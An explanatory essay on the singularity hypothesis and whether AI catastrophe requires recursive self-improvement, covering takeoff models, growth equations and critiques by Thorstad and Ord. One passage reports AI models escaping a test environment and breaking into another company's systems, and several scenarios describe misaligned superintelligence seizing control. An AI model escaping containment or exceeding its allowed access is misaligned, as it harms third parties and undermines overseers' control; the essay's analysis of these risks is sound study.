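# The singularity hypothesis and whether AI catastrophe requires recursive self-improvement

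## What the question asks

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that AI systems able to build better AI systems will set off accelerating growth in machine intelligence, until machines are far more intelligent than people and the course of human history changes. Some of the best-known arguments that AI could destroy humanity assume the hypothesis, so some critics infer that if it is wrong, most of the danger disappears. Other writers think AI could cause a disaster on that scale without runaway growth in machine intelligence.

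The philosopher David Thorstad is close to the critics. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that the growth claims behind the hypothesis lack support, and that doubting them is a promising way to resist the best-known argument for AI catastrophe, which comes from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He does not rule out other arguments for catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, conclude that self-improving AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for the destruction of humanity. How far these positions conflict depends on the meaning of a few terms that people tend to use loosely.

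### Self-improvement, weak and strong

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. The process can involve much more than one program rewriting its own code. Sienicki and Sienicki, for example, count a loop that runs through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists what one generation can pass to the next: better code and chip designs, better data (one model's output becomes training material for the next) and better division of labour among many AI agents.

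Companies disagree about how much of a model's improvement AI must carry out before the process counts as recursive self-improvement. The Los Angeles Times, in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), found that some count any feedback from AI on how to improve a model, while others count only fully autonomous improvement.

In the weak sense, AI helps people build AI, which already happens. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, treats bounded self-refinement as ordinary industrial practice. In the strong sense, AI does the work itself, and each improvement helps produce the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as a system that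 can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet" and that reaching it is not inevitable. By September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's model research, still under human supervision.

The strong sense has two ingredients, and either can be present without the other. Anthropic's definition concerns who does the research. An older scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses, concerns what gets better. A weakly self-improving system optimises its performance inside a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, while a strongly self-improving one gets better at improving. A laboratory could hand all its research to AI and find that each round yields less than the last. Or people could stay in charge while every new model makes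 them much more productive than the previous one did. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong level by mid-2026.

A participant in the online discussion *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* points out that real cases lie along a continuum. Some people see an early form of recursive self-improvement in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because it writes most of the code for its own improvements, although the loop is still incomplete.

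The necessity claim is that AI can cause a catastrophe only through recursive self-improvement. In the weak sense, this is nearly true by default. AI tools already help build the leading models, so almost any disaster that those models or their successors cause will have weak self-improvement in its history, just as it will have electricity. This doesn't show how large the danger is. Nor does it help the critic who argues that catastrophe is doubtful because it requires self-improvement, which is itself doubtful, since the weak kind is already happening. The critic's argument could work only in the strong sense, so "recursive self-improvement" has that sense below unless qualified.

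Even strong self-improvement may not lead to runaway growth. Genewein and colleagues leave open outcomes ranging from explosive growth to a loop that tapers out quickly. An intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965, is a large acceleration of AI progress that results from recursive self-improvement and produces years of advances in months or less. The singularity hypothesis goes further, since it requires the acceleration to last until machines are vastly more intelligent than people. As an illustration, Thorstad cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who considered a machine that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Refuting the singularity hypothesis would therefore not rule out a shorter explosion, such as one that produces five years of progress in six months and then levels off.

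Technology executives used the word "singularity" more freely in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). A year earlier he had written only of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which *AI singularity explained* (Shivam) notes is a much narrower claim. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun. He meant that AI has started to contribute to its own development and that science as a whole will speed up (Clark, *Import AI 477*, 2026). Both could be true even if growth never runs away. When a journalist asked the computer scientist Stuart Russell whether the singularity had arrived, he answered, "No, and nor does Altman" (TechCentral, *SA experts split on whether the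 singularity has begun*, 2026).

### Two sizes of catastrophe

A global catastrophe is harm on the scale of a severe pandemic or a nuclear war, from which humanity could recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki count it as an existential catastrophe if humans survive, perhaps in material comfort, but permanently lose any real influence over where civilisation goes.

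Thorstad notes growing agreement that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Showing that AI could kill a hundred million people therefore does not show that it could end humanity. That would also require explaining why the survivors could not rebuild.

One possible cause of either is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The system does not have to be malicious or conscious. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to ABC News, the models were looking for material that would help them complete the test. OpenAI did not intend the break-in. Misuse is a different problem, in which the system does what its user asks and the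 user wants to do harm.

### Superintelligence is a separate matter

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, however it came about. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. They rule out AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

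These definitions concern a level of ability and leave the route to it open. Genewein and colleagues discuss four routes from human-level AI: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive self-improvement. So "catastrophe needs superintelligence" and "catastrophe needs recursive self-improvement" are two different claims. People run them together because in the classic story the explosion is how superintelligence arrives. Four imaginary catastrophes pull them apart:

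| | With recursive self-improvement | Without recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| **With superintelligence** | AI systems take over AI research and build better successors every few weeks. The superintelligence at the end is misaligned and seizes control. | Human-led teams improve AI over several decades and finally reach superintelligence. It is misaligned and seizes control. |
| **Without superintelligence** | AI systems take over AI research, and progress surges and then stalls at expert level. Cheap copies spread before safeguards are ready, and attackers use them to cripple power and food supplies. | A terrorist group uses a biology model that people designed to make a virus, which causes a severe pandemic. |

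The necessity claim rules out any catastrophe in the right-hand column, and the claim that catastrophe needs superintelligence rules out any in the bottom row. The pandemic would be a counterexample to both claims. The slow superintelligence would be a counterexample only to the necessity claim, because a person could believe in it and still hold that nothing less than superintelligence could end humanity.

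The top right cell involves no contradiction, but it might not describe the world for long. Genewein and colleagues point out that the routes can run in parallel and boost one another. They also think that human-level systems no better than people at AI research could still speed it up, because there could be so many of them and they could run so fast. A company with such systems would have an obvious reason to use them for AI research. Human-led research would then tend to move into the left-hand column before it reached superintelligence, unless the loop gave poor returns or people deliberately held it back. Someone who thinks this move is unavoidable can say that superintelligence in practice requires recursive self-improvement. The two claims would then amount to the same thing for disasters that need superintelligence, but the pandemic in the bottom right cell would be as possible as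 before.

### A hard case: the models of late 2026

In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, notes that they were posted five hours apart. In August, OpenAI had published ten results, all with computer-checked proofs, on mathematical problems that had been open for a decade or more.

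Yet that same month two professors at the University of Sydney, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, described AI as "hopeless" at some tasks any child can do. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes them along with Bostrom, who complains that the models do not keep learning as they work, so using one is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Genewein and colleagues also mention weak planning and trouble with very long tasks.

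These models are moderately capable AI, meaning AI about as able as skilled people across many tasks, superhuman in some and not far beyond people overall. They are not superintelligent, since outdoing mathematicians is a long way from outdoing the best people in nearly all intellectual work. They are not narrow AI either, a term for systems like AlphaFold that are strong in one domain and may be weak elsewhere. "Moderately" describes a model's overall ability, and the model can be far better at particular tasks. These models can settle problems mathematicians had left open for a decade, and a model that remembers nothing of yesterday's work might still break into computers better than any person. The bottom row of the table can therefore include much more dangerous systems than the phrase "without superintelligence" suggests.

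It is less clear which column they belong in. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers that human scientists had submitted to a leading AI conference, and had those scientists grade the results. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at the rest, and kept going with approaches that had plainly failed. The study dates from the summer, so it is weak evidence about models released since, but it suggests how a system could excel wherever a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming, and still be poor at deciding what to try next. Because people still supervise the research, the models of late 2026 fit best in the right-hand column, close to the border.

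### What "requires" could mean

Someone who says that AI catastrophe requires recursive self-improvement might mean any of these:

1. Without it, AI cannot cause a catastrophe of any size.
2. Without it, AI cannot cause an existential catastrophe.
3. Without it, AI has little chance of causing a catastrophe.

One credible way for a biology model to cause a pandemic without recursive self-improvement is enough to refute the claim that AI catastrophe of any size requires it. It would not refute the same claim about existential catastrophe, because a counterexample there has to end in permanent harm. Sienicki and Sienicki deny that recursive self-improvement is necessary, but they accept that their reasons for taking less capable systems seriously do not show that such systems could cause an existential catastrophe.

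No single example can refute the probability reading. A critic can grant that all four cells of the table are possible and still hold that nearly all the danger is in the top left. This is probably the reading nearest to Thorstad's view. Write *C* for a catastrophe that AI causes and *R* for recursive self-improvement. Then

P(*C*) = P(*C* | *R*) × P(*R*) + P(*C* | not *R*) × P(not *R*)

where P(*C* | *R*) is the probability of catastrophe given that recursive self-improvement happens. The any-size reading sets P(*C* | not *R*) at zero. The existential reading does the same, with *C* limited to existential catastrophes. The probability reading only makes the number small.

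That number is different from the share of catastrophes in which self-improvement occurs. Suppose, for illustration, that recursive self-improvement has a 90% chance of happening and that the risk of catastrophe is 10% either way. Nine-tenths of the total risk then lies in worlds with self-improvement, although self-improvement adds nothing to it. People who expect self-improvement soon will naturally include it in most of their scenarios, but its presence there isn't evidence that the danger depends on it. The words "by way of" in the necessity claim matter for the same reason. Terrorists could release a virus they made with an old biology model in the same year that a company's AI began to build its own successors, and the two events might be unrelated.

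A necessary condition is one without which an outcome cannot happen, and a sufficient condition is one that guarantees it. Many important causes are neither. Smoking, for example, raises the risk of lung cancer, but plenty of smokers never get it and some people who never smoked do. Sienicki and Sienicki place recursive self-improvement in this category, as a possible "risk amplifier", since faster development could make adequate control harder to maintain. They add that the same research might also produce better tests and defences, so nobody can assume the net effect in advance. Recursive self-improvement could therefore be unnecessary for catastrophe and still be the largest single contributor to the risk.

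The singularity hypothesis can be necessary to an argument for AI catastrophe without being necessary for a catastrophe to happen. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the hypothesis as a premise, so if it is false their argument fails as it stands, though their conclusion might still be true for some other reason. Thorstad recognises this and asks those who have tried to argue without the hypothesis to show in much more detail how AI with less extraordinary powers could destroy humanity or permanently curtail its potential.

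## The argument that self-improving machines would run away

The argument for runaway growth rests on the fact that designing machines is intellectual work. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Such a machine could design better machines than people can, so Good thought there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that later writers often omit.

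Good (1959) had already sketched the idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Even so, his 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

### A chain of ever better machines

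*The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) fills in the steps between one clever machine and an explosion, which Good's passage moves through quickly. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. Because people designed the first machine, this means it can design one more intelligent than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

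A sequence can increase forever without growing much, though, as 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on never reaches 2. For an explosion, the steps have to stay large and come quickly. Most of the later debate is about whether they would.

Chalmers separates three levels of machine. AI, in his usage, is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is superintelligence, as far above people as people are above mice. The argument then has three premises:

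1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument as stated is compatible with a fairly slow explosion. All three premises also include the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research.

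Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on whether people build the first AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. It is doubtful that copying a brain in software is extendible either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy is not more intelligent. Machine learning does look extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, and so far this has worked for language models.

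The third premise is the explosion itself, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that whenever machines become more intelligent, they become better at designing intelligent machines by the same proportion. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But machines can be self-improving in the strong sense without exploding. If the first 10% gain makes possible only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started, however many generations follow.

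The thesis only has to hold for one type of system, over the hundred or so steps that lead to superintelligence. There is little evidence for it. Chalmers points out that a fairly small difference in design ability seems to make a very large difference to what gets designed. Alan Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made.

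Chalmers himself raises two further difficulties. The first is that the argument depends on how intelligence is measured. If it works for one measure, it will probably fail for the logarithm of that measure, on which equal percentage gains become equal steps. Anyone making the argument therefore needs to explain why their measure matches what people care about. The second is that the ability that amplifies itself may not be the ability that matters. Programming ability could plausibly amplify itself, since better programmers can write better programming systems, but an explosion in it might not improve the ability to do science, wage war or make peace. Chalmers suspects that enough other abilities would increase with it for the explosion to be interesting, but calls the extent of the correlation an open question.

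Put this way, the argument also doesn't have to start from a machine that surpasses people at everything, as Good's does. A system well below human level overall could in principle start the sequence if it were good enough at designing its successor. Chalmers considers motivation the most likely obstacle, rather than any technical or mathematical limit. People may not want to build AI+, or may prevent others from building it, or an AI+ may conclude that creating a more intelligent successor is not in its own interest.

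### How fast the climb would be

This argument doesn't establish a timetable. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asks how long it would take to get from a machine at roughly human level to one vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. He calls this interval the takeoff and distinguishes it from the question of when human-level AI will arrive. Someone could expect human-level AI to take a century and still expect the takeoff to last a week.

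A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so governments could try one policy, see it fail and try another, and universities could train new experts. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, which is enough time to put existing institutions to work on the problem but not to build new ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. Bostrom writes that "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", so the outcome depends on preparations people have already made. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, but he doesn't rule out a slow one.

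His reasoning rests on a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes. Bostrom acknowledges that the equation is only qualitative until someone says how to measure these quantities, but it separates two causes of fast growth, a large effort and easy improvement, which can act alone or together.

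He gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. A single missing insight might be holding back the whole field, so that a machine jumps from below human level to far above it when somebody finds the insight. A machine that reads as well as a ten-year-old but much faster could absorb the Library of Congress in a few weeks. A program that runs on cheap hardware could run on a thousand times more of it. He also quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that people see a wide gap between the "village idiot" and Einstein only because they are human, and that the two are almost the same point on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. A machine that improved steadily would then seem to cross the human range very quickly.

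Some of these reasons are weaker now. Language models were trained on much of the internet to reach their present abilities, so they already have much of the gain that Bostrom imagined arriving all at once. The leading models also run in enormous data centres, which nobody can make a thousand times larger just by ordering more hardware. Bostrom allowed for this possibility in the book. In 2014, a participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, made the general point that the spare text and hardware had probably been used up already, and that each could give only one boost.

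The argument then depends more on optimization power, the effort put into improving the system. At first this effort comes from programmers and the wider world, and it grows as a promising project attracts money and staff. At some point the system may contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, which Bostrom calls the crossover. After that, any gain in capability also increases the effort that goes into producing the next one.

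The crossover may be far off even for a system that seems very useful to its makers. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives only that much sooner. The guide breaks the chapter's argument into ten steps and identifies the step that gets an AI to the crossover as the most controversial. That step assumes that quick progress around human level will either explode by itself or bring the crossover close.

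Bostrom works out what would happen after the crossover in two cases. In the first, recalcitrance stays constant and the AI devotes all its intelligence to improving itself. Intelligence then grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. In the second, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. He supposes that steady human effort had been doubling the system's capacity every 18 months up to the crossover. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months. Capacity has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and the equation gives infinity at 18 months. He offers both cases as illustrations and expects physical limits to intervene before capacity becomes infinite in the second. Thorstad disputes the historical trend behind the assumption that recalcitrance falls.

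### The growth equation

A single equation covers both of these cases, or very nearly:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*

*A* is AI capability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is growing, *k* sets the overall pace, and the exponent *p* determines how strongly growth depends on current capability. Doubling *A* doubles the speed of growth if *p* = 1, quadruples it if *p* = 2, and multiplies it by only about 1.4 if *p* = 0.5. Constant recalcitrance corresponds to *p* = 1, and Bostrom's falling recalcitrance approaches *p* = 2 once the AI does nearly all the work.

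If each case starts at *A* = 1 with *k* = 1 per year, all three initially grow at one unit per year.

| Exponent | Solution | *A* after 0.9 years | *A* after 0.99 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5 | (1 + *t*/2)² | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| *p* = 1 | e^*t* | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| *p* = 2 | 1/(1 − *t*) | 10 | 100 |

After ten years, *A* is 36 in the first case and about 22,000 in the second. In the third, *A* has no value at ten years because it passes every finite level before the end of the first year. This is singular growth, and it happens in this equation whenever *p* is above 1. With these starting values, *A* becomes infinite after 1/(*p* − 1) years, which is one year for *p* = 2 and ten years for *p* = 1.1.

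Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. An exponential curve describes the growth of a bacterial population well until food runs short. A singular curve could likewise describe an intelligence explosion well over many orders of magnitude before it stops applying.

The exponent *p* describes the shape of growth, but takeoff speed also depends on *k*, so an argument that growth will not be singular does not show that it will be slow. With *p* = 1 and a doubling time of a few seconds, which Bostrom thinks possible in some scenarios, a machine would go from human level to superintelligence within minutes without any singularity. If *p* were 1.1 and *k* were small enough, there would be a singularity, but it would be centuries away.

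### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Whether *p* is above 1 depends on how research works. Economists have a standard model of this, semi-endogenous growth theory, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain technological progress in general. As Ord sets it out, technology *A* improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1 − β)

where *L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive they are. The other two letters stand for two kinds of friction.

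The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. Twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much, because some work on the same problem and all have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the staff raises output by only about 41%. The exponent β, which is above zero, allows for ideas getting harder to find. Each time *A* doubles, the percentage growth that a fixed staff can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β. Growth in this model is therefore always slower than exponential if the number of human researchers is constant. Jones attributed the real economy's exponential growth to exponential growth in the number of people.

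AI changes the model by making researchers out of technology. Let *A* be the computational efficiency of an AI system that can do research as well as a person, and let *C* be the amount of computing power that a company devotes to research. Twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so the research workforce is *L* = *CA*. Putting this into the equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ *C*^λ *A*^λ *A*^(1 − β) = δ *C*^λ *A*^(1 + λ − β)

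If *C* changes slowly enough to count as constant, this is the growth equation again, with *k* = δ*C*^λ and

*p* = 1 + λ − β

Doubling efficiency now has two opposite effects on the percentage growth rate. It doubles the workforce, which multiplies the rate by 2^λ, and it uses up easy ideas, which divides the rate by 2^β. Growth is singular (*p* > 1) exactly when the first effect is larger, which means λ > β or, since β is positive, λ/β > 1.

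Much of the literature calls the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort and writes it as *r*. When the research workforce grows steadily, *r* is the number of times that efficiency doubles for each doubling of the workforce. Ord uses *r* for the exponent instead, but below *p* means the exponent and *r* means the ratio. Both equal 1 at the border, but they can differ elsewhere. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, *r* is 2 and *p* is 1.3. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, *r* is still 2 but *p* is only 1.1. Starting from *A* = 1 and *k* = 1 per year, the first process reaches its singularity in a little over three years and the second takes ten. An estimate of *r* can therefore show which side of the border research is on, but not how sharply growth would accelerate.

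The model also keeps *p* below 2, because λ cannot exceed 1 and β is above zero. This narrowly rules out the most dramatic row of the table.

The equation also leaves out gains in intelligence. *A* is efficiency here, so as it grows, the AI researchers only become more numerous or faster. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But he warns that even unlimited efficiency might not produce a system that surpasses people at everything. Recent progress has relied heavily on training with answers that a computer can check, and more computing might not help where there are no such answers. This is a modern form of Chalmers's worry about correlated abilities.

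The equation also cannot represent some forms of growth between exponential and singular. Ord imagines a population of *A* AI researchers, each of whom becomes slightly more productive as the population grows, because they pick up ideas from the others. If each researcher's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of *A*, then d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *A* log *A*. Growth is then faster than any exponential, but *A* is finite at every date. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the word "singularity", preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

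### Improvement comes in rounds

All of the equations so far assume that each tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. But in any research programme, somebody has to train the new model, write the new code or build the chip factory before it can contribute. Ord argues that this delay determines whether growth can be singular at all.

If improvement is continuous, the case *p* = 2 blows up after one year. If improvement instead arrives once a year, with each gain equal to the square of the current level, *A* goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. This growth is very fast, but it never becomes singular, because a finite number of finite steps leads to a finite level, however large the steps are. *A* can pass every finite level by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds of improvement happen before that date.

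That brings in the generation time, the time that one round of improvement takes. Let *T*ₙ be the generation time of round *n*, and Δ*A*ₙ the amount that the round adds to capability. Ord's singularity theorem states that

*A*(*t*) has a singularity if and only if Σ*T*ₙ converges and Σ Δ*A*ₙ diverges to +∞

Growth is singular exactly when the generation times shrink toward zero so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time, and the gains over those generations add up without limit. If only finitely many generations fit in before a given date, capability is still finite on that date. If infinitely many fit in but their gains add up to a finite total, capability stays below a fixed limit. If both conditions hold, capability passes every level by a fixed date.

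Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose runner has to cover infinitely many ever-shorter distances. Rounds can shrink toward zero length and still fail to meet it. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, and only about 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years. The requirement on gains is easier to meet. Adding the same amount every round is more than enough, and even gains of 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on would do, because their sum also grows without limit.

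Two of his examples show that growth without a singularity can be much faster, for decades, than growth with one. In the first, round *n* takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability, *A*, by 2^*A*. Starting from 1, *A* reaches 2, 8 and 2,048, and then, after two years and a month, a number more than 600 digits long. There is no singularity because the rounds shorten slightly too slowly for *A* to reach infinity in a finite time. In the second, round *n* takes slightly less time, 1/*n*^1.01 years, but adds only 1/*n* to *A*. After two years and a month, *A* is about 3, and after fifty years it is about 70. It does have a singularity, because *A* reaches infinity a little over a century from the start. Over the next decade, though, the first process would be far more worrying.

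Observers also cannot recognise singular growth from a speed-up alone. Ord points out that a measure of AI could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on forever, yet stay finite at every date. A reader of the economic models might mistake this pattern for the beginning of a singularity. Whether growth is singular depends on how the generation time changes, and Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times.

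Using rounds also partly answers the complaint that everything depends on the scale. If a quantity grows past every limit by some date, so does its logarithm, so switching between them doesn't change whether there is a singularity. Some changes of scale do matter. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes on one kind of task can go to infinity on a particular day, but this only means that the system has reached 100% accuracy on that task.

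### Solomonoff's doublings, with and without a floor

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave the neatest case of a shrinking generation time. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected extremely rapid technological growth once machines could improve themselves. In the version that Ord describes, computing speed doubles every two years thanks to the work of researchers, and then AI systems take over that work. When they have doubled the speed of computers they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them one year. The one after takes half a year, then three months, then six weeks. The total is

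2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and at the end of four years computing speed is infinite. Both conditions of the theorem hold, since the rounds fit into a finite time and each one doubles the speed. Chalmers adds a gain in quality to the same story. If each successor is also 10% more intelligent than its maker, then intelligence goes to infinity in those four years too.

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, however fast the researchers think, because a factory needs that long to produce the new chips. (Real factories take much longer.) The first four doublings take as long as before, but after that the rounds stop getting shorter.

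| Time since the start | Speed with no floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2 | 2 |
| 36 months | 4 | 4 |
| 42 months | 8 | 8 |
| 45 months | 16 | 16 |
| 46.5 months | 32 | 16 |
| 48 months | beyond every finite level | 32 |
| 60 months | no value | 512 |
| 72 months | no value | 8,192 |

Speed now grows exponentially instead of reaching a singularity. It doubles every three months, which is a sixteenfold increase every year. In Chalmers's version, the first four years now contain five generations instead of infinitely many, and intelligence rises by 61% in that time.

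Sixteenfold growth in a year is still extraordinary, since the same progress would take eight years at the original pace of one doubling every two years. It would be an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense of years of progress squeezed into months, provided that greater speed brings greater ability. Thorstad notes that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every three months, it would take two and a half years. The floor removes the vertical line from the graph, but much of the reason for worrying about it remains.

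There very likely seems to be some minimum time that each round of improvement must take. Ord lists loops of very different lengths. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, while improving the way a company trains its next model takes months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools, in seconds. But a scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so a fixed model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will soon run out of useful changes. The loops that could lead to much greater progress all include slow steps.

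### Phases and ceilings

In Ord's account, an explosion with a minimum generation time goes through several phases. At first, human researchers drive ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. A model with a singularity might fit the data from this phase very well. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate than before. Finally, capability levels off as it nears some upper limit.

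In the factory example, the rounds get shorter until month 45, when steep exponential growth begins. If speed were capped at a million times the original, growth would have to end before the end of year eight.

This sequence assumes that each round improves capability by a constant percentage. If each round instead added a constant amount, growth after the floor would be linear and much less explosive. Ord finds the constant percentage quite plausible but doesn't claim to have shown it.

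Several things could set the ceiling. Even a perfect reasoner could not predict a chaotic system far ahead or learn the result of an experiment without running it. Energy and materials are finite, and expanding beyond the solar system would be slow. Long before those limits matter, AI might reach the limits of silicon chips, or of neural networks on any chip. Training data could run out in areas where people have never written down what they know. The first system to enter the loop might also have a design flaw that its successors inherit and cannot overcome.

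These ceilings are at very different heights. Ord observes that discussions of recursive self-improvement sometimes assume that it would reach the highest one, producing a machine that is practically omniscient or perfectly rational. An explosion that stopped at the limits of its training data might instead produce systems that write software better than any team of engineers but lack the kinds of skill that people learn only by practice.

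## Reasons to doubt runaway growth, and the estimates that test them

An intelligence explosion could stop at a low ceiling, or fail to start because each improvement does too little to speed up the next. Thorstad gives five reasons to expect growth to slow long before machines are far beyond people. Economists have also begun to estimate some of the disputed quantities, above all the returns to research effort, *r*. With no other constraints, fully automated research would accelerate if *r* is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

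### Extraordinary claims

Thorstad first places the burden of proof on supporters of the singularity hypothesis. He thinks that growth as fast and prolonged as the hypothesis requires is improbable at the outset, so they need strong evidence that it will happen, not just that it could. He uses world population as a cautionary example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

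Population history also provides some evidence for runaway growth. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that population growth had sped up over the past million years, roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. So growth has accelerated over a very long period at least once, though that acceleration ended.

A more direct reason to take the idea seriously is the size of the workforce that AI could supply. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from OpenAI's computing power, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day, so this computing power could do the work of 20 million researchers, within a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI reaches expert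 level without costing more to run than it does today. Even so, anyone who thinks progress would slow sharply if companies lost nine-tenths of their researchers should expect a workforce this large to make some difference.

Bigger claims about growth also need more evidence. Thorstad argues against growth through many orders of magnitude. Someone who expects AI progress to run ten times faster for two years and then slow down needs much less evidence.

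### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad argues that research gets harder over time because the easiest discoveries are made first, just as the easiest fish are caught first in a pond that is never restocked. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, it led to less than one. Computer chips are the closest example to AI. Their capacity kept doubling about every two years, but maintaining that pace took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad adds that AI researchers would face the same problem, because they would be searching for the same remaining discoveries.

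People who expect an explosion mostly accept that research gets harder as it advances. The growth model already includes this as β, and an explosion depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The chip example is quite favourable to their view. From 1971 to 2014, capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which puts *r* at around 5. Chip research became much harder, but chips improved faster still. If chips had been doing the research, and each doubling of capacity had doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated.

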